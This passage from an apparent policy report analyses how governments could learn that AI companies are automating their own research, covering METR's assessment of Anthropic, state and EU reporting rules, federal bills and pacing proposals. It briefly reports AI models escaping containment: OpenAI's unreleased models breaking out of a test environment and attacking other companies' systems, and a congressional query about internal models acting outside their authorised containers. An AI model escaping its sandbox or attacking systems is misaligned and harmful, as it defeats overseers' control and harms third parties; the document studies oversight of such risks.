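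Outside assessors are currently the best placed to check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has given the METR team company equipment and workspace in its offices. Assessors with this access can ask a researcher what a number means and look for records that contradict it. They can also publish conclusions drawn from evidence they can't publish. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, reported that examples missing from the public Risk Report had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

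An assessment needs more than access to be useful for early warning. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Repeatability is especially important here because even excellent studies might never show a trend if each one uses new methods.

Repeating METR's study every quarter at three companies, with the same staffing, would take about seven people working full time all year. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding qualified people with no financial stake in the companies may be harder, and so may getting access to the companies. OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks testing its system for monitoring agents, but that test did not measure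 how fast OpenAI's research is moving.

An assessor that works inside several companies also becomes a target for anyone who wants their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Companies reasonably worry about copying confidential data to such an organisation. Having assessors work on company equipment inside company offices, as METR now does at Anthropic, addresses much of that concern.

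The bigger weakness is that assessors depend on the company's permission. Anthropic could decline METR's requests during the study, and it can still require redactions in future studies or end the arrangement. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, but it can't order Anthropic to hand over a document or slow its research.

A politician's request may not get a full answer either. In August 2026, the US congressman Greg Casar led a letter to Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. One question was how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed-off computing environment it is supposed to stay in. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the reply did not address this question, did not include the logs he had asked for, and did not fully answer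 most of the other questions. He set a new deadline of 15 September, but a single member of Congress cannot enforce it.

A congressional committee can compel disclosure by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The journalist Kelsey Piper called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that Congress should want to see METR's full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. A subpoena would get around the redactions, because the unredacted evidence already exists and a committee could read it in a closed session. A court can also compel evidence, but only as part of a case, and it will often seal trade secrets from the public.

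Subpoenas are better for checking a warning than for giving one, because someone has to suspect a problem before asking for the documents, and the company may spend months contesting the order. A subpoena also can't produce a figure that the company never recorded. If Anthropic had not labelled its computing use by purpose in the spring, a committee that asked in November would at best get an estimate reconstructed later.

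Piper's proposal could also discourage outside assessments. Anthropic is an obvious company to subpoena partly because it let METR in, and METR described what was missing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no comparable assessment with redacted passages for a committee to demand. If Congress subpoenaed only Anthropic, other companies might conclude that it is safer to refuse outside assessors or keep fewer records. A committee could avoid much of this problem by demanding the same few figures, for the same months, from all three companies.

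Congress would not have to do this every quarter if the companies published their indexes and gave the exact figures to a government body, with outside assessors checking the records. A committee could then subpoena only a company that stopped publishing, or one whose assessors reported that it had refused them something important.

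## What laws and bills require companies to report about internal use

In December 2026 no federal law required AI companies to report regularly on internal use, so a congressional committee that wanted the figures would have needed a subpoena. California and the European Union already had rules that relate to internal use, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Each rule could serve as an early warning only if the reports it required would have shown the recipient that AI research was speeding up.

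| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 (the AI Act duties behind it) |
| Who is covered | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Almost the same companies | Companies that signed the Code and offer the most capable general-purpose models |
| What they report about internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | The same | How a model is used, including to develop other models |
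| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to | At launch, then in updates |
| Public access | None | None | None to the full report |

### California's summaries

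Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duties on internal use apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that meets both thresholds is covered even if it never releases the model.

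Each large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment it makes of that risk.

This report may not give the early warning that advocates want, because the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Faster AI research isn't on the list. A company whose research had doubled in speed could truthfully report that its internal models posed no catastrophic risk without mentioning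 the speedup.

The subject would still come up if the company's own safety policy treated acceleration as a risk, as Anthropic's does. But in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2" when its private estimate was almost 2. It could have used the same words in a summary for California. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's statement was true, so the law would probably have allowed it. California's officials might have learned only that the speed-up was below 2.

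On the default schedule, each company would have sent three summaries by early October 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The office has to produce an annual report starting in January 2027, but the report only has to cover safety incidents, so it may not include the number of summaries received.

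A warning could also get stuck inside the government. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The clause doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. It doesn't explicitly ban sharing them, but a cautious official who read about a sharp acceleration might doubt that they could tell the federal government.

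The Institute for Progress found that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California agreed the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for incident reports.

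### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments repealed and replaced the original text.

New York's rule on internal use is now nearly identical to California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, as published by Public.Law, requires the same "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", so it would miss a speed-up for the same reason. No company has had to file a summary in New York yet. The first would be due around the end of March 2027 if companies keep to the three-month schedule.

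New York's officials will have more authority over the summaries than California's, though. In New York, a company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to choose a reasonable one and give notice. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. If California doesn't share its summaries, New York's could become the main way for other states and federal agencies to learn from these filings.

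New York's annual report can also cover more than California's. It may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or create security risks. The office could use the report to publish an industry-wide trend in internal use. But the first report isn't due until January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher.

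The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires companies to register. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years and after certain changes. Kwon and Casper regard registration as a partial improvement on SB 53, because the state learns which companies are covered but not which models they use internally. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could perhaps ask for a list of internal models. But a two-year-old list would be nearly useless, since Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Model 2 in about six months.

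The geographic limits of state laws may also exclude some internal models. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That clearly covers a product with customers across the country, but it might not cover a model that only a company's staff in San Francisco can use.

New York was still setting up its system in late 2026. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported on 21 September that the office had made its first full-time hire. Registration opened on 10 November, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates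 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office will need enough staff time to compare each summary with the previous one, or even excellent summaries will be of little use as a warning.

Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU Code of Practice

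The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Measure 7.1 of the Code requires each signatory to send the European AI Office a Model Report. Among other things, the report must describe how the signatory has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. If a new model writes most of a company's training code, the company should therefore disclose this in its report. Neither American law has a similar requirement.

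Such a description would tell the AI Office that a company was automating its research, but probably not that the research was speeding up, because the Code doesn't ask for a measurement. "Our engineers use the model for most coding tasks" could have been true of Anthropic in both late 2025 and mid-2026, although its engineers each merged more than three times as much code in the second period. Even with a new description every year or half-year, it would be hard to see a trend.

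The Code's update requirements help a little. Signatories must revise a report when a model's capabilities change materially, and at least every six months if the model is among their most capable on the market. Kwon and Casper note that the Code's examples of a material change include access to more tools and an increase in inference compute. Because these examples are about what makes a model more capable or risky, a company that started running 100 times as many copies of an unchanged model might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to update.

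The larger problem is timing, because a company only has to send a Model Report when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its processes. Under this rule, the AI Office would have heard about Mythos Preview no earlier than its launch, and might have heard nothing about Model 2.

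Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most internal models. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use". Under one of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the legal articles), a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal models nearly always run inside such a system, with tools and access to the company's code. Kwon and Casper also think the exemption for scientific research shouldn't apply to work on a commercial model.

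If this argument is right, a company might have to send the AI Office a Model Report soon after internal use began. Measure 7.1 would then provide an early warning, at least of heavier use. But nobody has tested the argument, and a company could reply that its researchers use the model in California, not in the EU.

### What the rules leave to the companies

Kwon and Casper compared these rules in January 2026 and identified three kinds of weakness: the rules' scope is unclear, they require assessments too infrequently for systems that keep changing, and regulators depend on what companies tell them.

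Both state laws require a framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company that let 50 researchers run agents all day might still consider this testing.

Kwon and Casper illustrate how fixed assessments fall behind with a hypothetical model that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to count as material under the company's own criteria. Internal use can grow in the same way. If agents take on 5% more of the research each week, they will be doing nearly twice as much after 13 weeks, but no one week's increase would have seemed worth reporting.

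Officials' dependence on companies matters most when the reports are meant to give early warning. Both state laws require summaries but not the underlying data, and neither gives officials an independent way to check them. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to reach an uncertain estimate of the company's acceleration. An official with a few pages from the company could hardly do better, even if the company tried to help.

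*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the best defence of starting this way. It argues that policymakers who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave society exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. That aim is reasonable, but the summaries can't provide evidence about research automation unless companies choose to write about it, and researchers outside the government can't study the summaries in any case.

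### A common format for the reports

Companies could make the summaries much more useful without any change in the law. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues designed a single reporting format that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. It covers two dangers, an AI model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses one. For each, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, these are roughly what it can do, whether it shows any tendency to do harm, and how much access and supervision it has.

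The format is mainly about safety, but research automation affects both means and opportunity. A model that can run experiments alone is more capable, and a company that lets it do so has given it more access. Companies could add figures that are directly useful for early warning, such as the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments, which the Institute for Progress recommends. If Anthropic and OpenAI had included those figures in their California summaries each quarter, the Office of Emergency Services would have had a good record of rising automation by the summer of 2026, though it would have needed other figures to tell whether progress had sped up.

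Figures on use should cover all of a company's models, even if the safety argument covers only one. Delaney and colleagues say that a report in this format can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, which saves effort when the question is whether a company's riskiest model is safe. But a report on Astra alone would have shown a collapse in use in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted the model and researchers moved most of the work to others.

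Nobody has to follow the format. New York's law has a section on the office's rulemaking authority, which might allow the office to prescribe what a summary contains. California would probably need to amend SB 53 to do the same.

California may expand its AI safety law. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations that include transparency into automated AI research, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI had asked in August for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). These are only recommendations, and their effect would depend heavily on how the law defines recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes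 it as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". If companies had to report only at that point, Anthropic would not have had to tell California about its twofold speed-up in 2026, because people were still directing the research.

### Federal proposals

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, and on the security and testing of those models. The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Officials would have learned from the reports that a large model was coming, but not how much of the companies' work AI was doing.

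Several bills would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and models. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the company, so officials would have little leverage over a company that never releases its model.

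The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would extend the states' approach to the whole country. According to the Institute for Progress, companies would periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Because one federal department would receive the summaries from every covered company, they should be easier to compare. But a summary of catastrophic risk sent to the Commerce Department would be no more likely to mention faster research than one sent to California.

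The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, is the only one of these bills that explicitly covers the danger. It would require reports on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models could very likely do this.

However, the bill applies if the model has shown this ability "when unprompted". Nearly all the research automation of 2026 was prompted by a person who gave an agent a task. METR thinks this kind of work accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company could argue that the clause doesn't cover a model that speeds up research only when its researchers ask it to. If Congress wants an early warning, it should probably delete "when unprompted". It would also need to ask for repeated figures, since a report that a model can accelerate research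 doesn't show whether the acceleration is 1.2-fold or threefold.

Congress had passed neither 2026 bill by mid-November, and Newsom was still criticizing the federal government's "reckless failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight".

The most detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, is a blueprint for legislation rather than a bill. It comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and would cover companies that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. These companies would send the government a confidential report on the automation of their research every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change.

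ARI wants the reports to rely on figures an inspector could audit, especially the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each area of research. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. Companies would also report what fraction of the AI's output a person examines, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for reviewers to check it properly.

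Even one of these quarterly reports would have made the growth of automation in 2026 obvious. The share of OpenAI's computing used for internal coding rose 100-fold over six months, which at a steady rate is tenfold per quarter, or a doubling about every four weeks. If the regulator treated a doubling as a material change, OpenAI would have had to file roughly once a month. ARI leaves the definition of "material" to the regulator, and that choice would largely determine how early the warning came. Too low a threshold would produce more filings than officials could review, while too high a threshold would mean companies rarely had to file under the four-day rule.

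The reports alone would not prove that progress was accelerating, but ARI would also have federal staff test companies' models, including those they use internally. Officials could then compare increases in automation with increases in test scores, which none of the existing rules allows. The public would see much less, because ARI would require public summaries only of safety, evaluation and oversight, along with combined reports on the whole industry.

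Two smaller provisions in ARI would make honest reporting more likely. It would penalise companies for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. It would also let an inspector follow up a worrying report by examining the company's records, which no one can do with a summary under SB 53.

ARI also claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, federal policy may be making the lack of reporting worse. A company that can't release a model can usually still use it for research, so blocking the release widens the gap between the company's internal and public models, and outsiders don't get the launch documents that would have described the model.

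ARI's plan would get the numbers to a regulator even in quarters when a company would rather not share them, whereas the Institute for Progress prefers voluntary publication.

### Securities filings

ARI modelled its reports on securities law, and by late 2026 the disclosures that law requires had become a source of information about AI research. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must describe the main risks to the company's business, and investors can sue if it leaves out or misstates something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important.

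None of these rules mentions AI research, but when a company's whole business is AI models, the speed of its research and the limits it has promised to put on that research are clearly important to investors. Anthropic therefore disclosed in its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026 that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy.

Anyone could read that filing on the day it came out, unlike a summary sent to California. Anthropic also had more reason to word it carefully than it would a blog post, because a misleading sentence could cost it a lot of money. For readers who want reliable information, this works better than what most of the AI laws provide.

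The S-1 is a poor early warning, however. It was filed five days after METR published its assessment, and a company files an S-1 when it wants to raise money, whether or not its research is speeding up. Once its shares are trading, the company must file regular reports and announce certain events, such as bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days. A sudden acceleration in AI research is not one of those events, but ARI's four-day rule would in effect add it.

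The filing requirement also affects companies unevenly. Companies that stay private don't have to file these documents. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has filed them for years. But it earns so much from advertising that its lawyers could conclude a doubling in DeepMind's research speed wasn't material to Alphabet as a whole, which Anthropic could not plausibly claim about its own research.

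Risk sections are also hard to use as a measure. Lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong because companies get sued for omissions, and the same general warning can appear year after year while the facts change. Changes in wording since the previous filing are often the useful information. State officials could also compare a company's public filing with its confidential summary for the same months, and ask for an explanation if the company had told investors about an acceleration but left it out of the summary.

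## Which decisions a report on internal use could inform

Anthropic reported in its November filing that it had met its own acceleration threshold, but not what anyone would do about it. A common objection to early warnings is that they are useless unless the recipients have already decided how to respond.

A report on internal use can help a government decide what to investigate, even if the government has no plan for responding to it. Suppose a government learns that a company's agents do five times as much research work as they did six months ago. It can ask how fast the company's compute efficiency is improving, send assessors, and check whether people still review changes to the training pipeline. But it couldn't sensibly limit the company's research on that figure alone, because the extra work may not have sped up progress at all.

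A limit also takes time to design. If Anthropic had published its private estimate in August 2026, outsiders would probably have gained six to twelve weeks of warning. A government that then needed six months to agree on a response would have taken more than twice as long as the time gained.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

The companies' own safety policies contain the nearest thing to a response decided in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them, and the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover automated AI research. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy and, for the other two companies, the versions METR compared in December 2025.

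| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The pace of AI progress, or whether AI could replace the research staff | How much a model helps researchers, or how fast it produces a new generation of models | The pace of AI progress, or whether AI could replace a research team |
| Level | Twice the baseline pace | "High": like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or a superhuman AI researcher | A substantial acceleration, with twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example |
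| Who judges | The company, though a trust can request outside review | The company, with an internal safety group | The company |
| What follows | More monitoring, security work and testing | At High, safeguards before release and security during development. At Critical, safeguards during development too | Extra security and safety measures |

Anthropic's definition is the most detailed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is two years of baseline progress in one year. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive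 cost would also meet the threshold.

A company moving twice as fast as before might meet Anthropic's threshold, but it would have to move five times as fast as in 2024 to reach OpenAI's Critical level on speed.

The thresholds also use different baselines. Progress across the industry sped up by 90% in the spring of 2024, so a company that has since doubled its pace would be moving about 3.8 times as fast as before that spring. Google DeepMind's baseline comes mostly from the slower years, so the pace part of its threshold is easier to meet than Anthropic's, although Google DeepMind's threshold also requires that AI caused the acceleration.

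Companies can rewrite these thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the former, as it explained in the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). By the August risk report, it had updated the threshold again, to compare the pace of progress with the fastest stretch before AI helped much. This comparison is reasonable because it stops the 2024 speed-up from counting as automation, but by adopting it Anthropic also made its own threshold harder to meet.

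### How Anthropic declared its threshold met

Anthropic changed its public position several times in two weeks, mostly in drafts of a document for investors.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
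| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its existing models had shown. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

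Allowing a company to decide based on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waits for benchmark scores will decide late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them.

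Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR wrote five days before the declaration. METR drew the figure of 1.97 from the private risk report, and the public version called AI a key factor in the faster trend continuing up to 15 July. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

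The choice of baseline could easily determine whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold. If the company's fastest stretch without much AI help was 10% faster than the average that produced the 1.97, the acceleration that counts under the policy would be only 1.79. Writing on 6 November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

If METR's suspicion about July is correct, the declaration came 118 days late. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would have made as much progress as it used to make in nearly eight months.

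### What changed at Anthropic afterwards

Very little changed in public during the first month. Anthropic said that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. A week later it filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share. At the middle of that range, the company would raise about $59 billion before costs. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its safety policy as current.

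The policy's most relevant plan for this situation describes a state Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which the company would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Those records could also show which experiments AI had designed and how much of its work people had checked, which would make reports on internal use much easier to produce.

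Anthropic also plans security research, systematic checks of whether its models are pursuing unintended goals, and better testing of its safeguards. Part of this work can't count as a response to the declaration, because Anthropic had already finished it. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration.

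Nothing in these plans requires Anthropic to slow down, though it may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The policy lists more demanding measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing to mean that the company won't pace development by itself and that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement. It also interprets the filing as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to respond to reaching its own threshold only with more monitoring.

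Anthropic had decided in advance what to do at the threshold, but this was mostly to watch more closely. For the threshold to slow development, a government would have to require it.

### What governments are asked to do

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it would be a good way to address those risks. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

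The Institute for Progress examined these claims and found evidence for rapid progress towards automation. The other two claims rested more on qualitative arguments, but the institute could not rule them out. It also thought "pacing" was too vague to be a policy, since the word could mean anything from extra testing to a ban, and proposed a conditional plan instead.

Under this plan, the government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or researching how to make AI safer and society more resilient.

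Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for automated research on more capable models, 25% for customers and 15% for safety. After it crosses a threshold, it might have to cut the research share to 30% and divide the rest between customers and safety. The company would still use all its chips, and AI could still improve much faster than in 2026.

Tying limits to a threshold, such as a threefold acceleration of AI progress, has a political advantage because people who disagree about the future can agree on the threshold. People who expect automation to bring only a slight speedup at most give up little by accepting limits they don't expect to apply, while those who expect explosive progress get limits when they matter most.

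The plan does not yet have numbers, however, and the Institute for Progress leaves open which activities to pace, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how long officials would have to decide. Reports on internal use could help with all three. A government would struggle to choose a limit on automated research without knowing how much of it companies already do, and it would need the same figures afterwards to check that the computing power had moved. This is partly why the institute also recommends developing technology to verify how data centres are used, including a fully verifiable data centre, and discussing guidelines with China.

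### What officials did after METR's assessment

METR publicly put the question to officials in its assessment on 5 November. Over the next month, no official appears to have ordered or forbidden anything because of it.

The closest official act came on 18 November, when California published recommendations that included a power to cap recursive self-improvement. METR's finding may have made them more urgent, but officials are unlikely to have drafted them in 13 days, and OpenAI had been asking the state to strengthen its law since August. New York's new registration portal and enforcement unit were preparations for a law due to take effect on 1 January.

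Some federal steps are also relevant but were not responses to METR. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei mentions a White House accord that supports steps similar to his proposal, made earlier in the autumn, for evaluators inside companies. A journalist and a blogger, not legislators, responded to METR's findings by calling for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

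This case supports the doubt about unplanned responses. The finding was alarming and came from a credible source, but no law required any official to act on it. A month is a short time for a legislature, though, so the case doesn't show that governments will ignore such warnings.

### Whether reporting is too weak

Some people think reports would be inadequate even if governments read them carefully. Under one proposal, once a company started using a model internally, it would also have to offer the model to researchers at rival companies.

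Sharing internal research agents with rivals is meant to reduce the competitive advantage of automated research. Suppose one company builds the best coding agent, and a rival has better data for training a model on biology. Today the first company can use its agent to catch up in biology while the rival works with a weaker one. If both had the agent, the rival could combine it with its own data and build the better biology model. Companies would then have less reason to rush to build the best research agent, since everyone else would benefit from it too. Rivals would also learn the size of a company's internal lead immediately, and their safety teams might find dangers that the developer had missed.

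Requiring companies to give competitors access to their internal models would probably speed up the industry in the short term. METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 for Anthropic alone but 1.4 with all developers included, so access to Anthropic's best models might help the others catch up. The requirement could also give companies a reason to invest less, but that effect would come later, if at all, because they also build coding models to sell. A company could offer its competitors a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and a regulator would need considerable technical skill to notice. Giving access to outside assessors instead would provide most of the safety testing without helping competitors.

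Others want development to stop. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that it would probably go very badly. He points out that governments could stop the companies, or the companies could stop themselves. On this view, a quarterly report would only track a disaster as it unfolded. The view is strongest if acceleration compounds, as Cotra fears it could, because each month of waiting would then be more dangerous than the last.

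Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose large benefits. He does want to slow development, with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. His company would profit from continuing, so some suspicion is reasonable, though his proposed limits would also apply to the company.

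A government would still need reports if it limited the pace of internal AI research or banned it completely. Internal research is much harder to see than a product launch, so the government would need figures on internal computing to know whether companies had obeyed a ban.

### Whether governments should wait

The opposite view is that a government acting on such an uncertain number would do more harm than one that waited. A limit on research would certainly do some harm, possibly by delaying new medicines and economic growth, while its benefits would depend on an estimate. METR's published analyses put Anthropic's acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR acknowledged that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence. If the true figure were 1.1, a government would be restricting research over what might be an ordinary fluctuation.

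Legal rules need more precise measurements than news coverage does. The Institute for Security and Technology argued in June 2026 that a duty to track recursive self-improvement can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it. As a precedent, it noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident. METR has since shown that skilled assessors can estimate acceleration at one company, but not that two teams would reach the same answer. A company facing a costly limit would dispute the method.

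These are good reasons not to impose a limit automatically when one number crosses a line. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.9 and estimates varied as much as METR's confidence interval suggests, more than a third of them would be 2 or higher, so whether the limit applied would depend largely on chance.

They are weaker reasons for doing nothing. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and how much harm it does depends on the same unknown number. A government without a plan may also panic when something goes wrong and adopt a worse policy, such as the ban on new data centres that the Institute for Progress fears.

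### What a government could do at 1.3, 2 or 3

Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. To see how much this matters, suppose that at the old pace AI would be able to carry out some dangerous kind of cyberattack in 18 months, that preparing a defence takes nine months, and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed for Anthropic.

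| | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the dangerous capability | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Time to spare if work on the defence starts now | 5 months | None | 3 months too late |
| Time to spare if it starts in three months | 2 months | 3 months too late | 6 months too late |
| Pace if the company stopped using AI for research | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

At a pace of 1.3, a government has time to learn more. It could require quarterly figures on internal use, hire people who can check them and start work on the defence. A limit on automated research would be hard to justify, because it would lower the pace only to 1.06 and the defence would be ready without it.

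If the true speed-up is 2, the government should start on the defence immediately and put assessors inside all the leading companies, not just the one that invited them. It should also decide in advance what would justify a limit, such as a higher pace in two successive reports together with a fall in human review. It could reasonably require companies to keep enough people reviewing changes to their training pipelines, which would slow research a little and make hidden errors less likely.

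At a pace of 3, starting work on the defence now is too late, which makes a temporary limit on using AI for research much easier to justify. If the company stopped that use entirely and its pace fell to 1.4 straight away, the capability would arrive in about 13 months, leaving about four months to spare. A partial limit like the one the Institute for Progress proposes would gain less time. It would have to cut the pace from 3 to 2 to leave just enough time for the defence.

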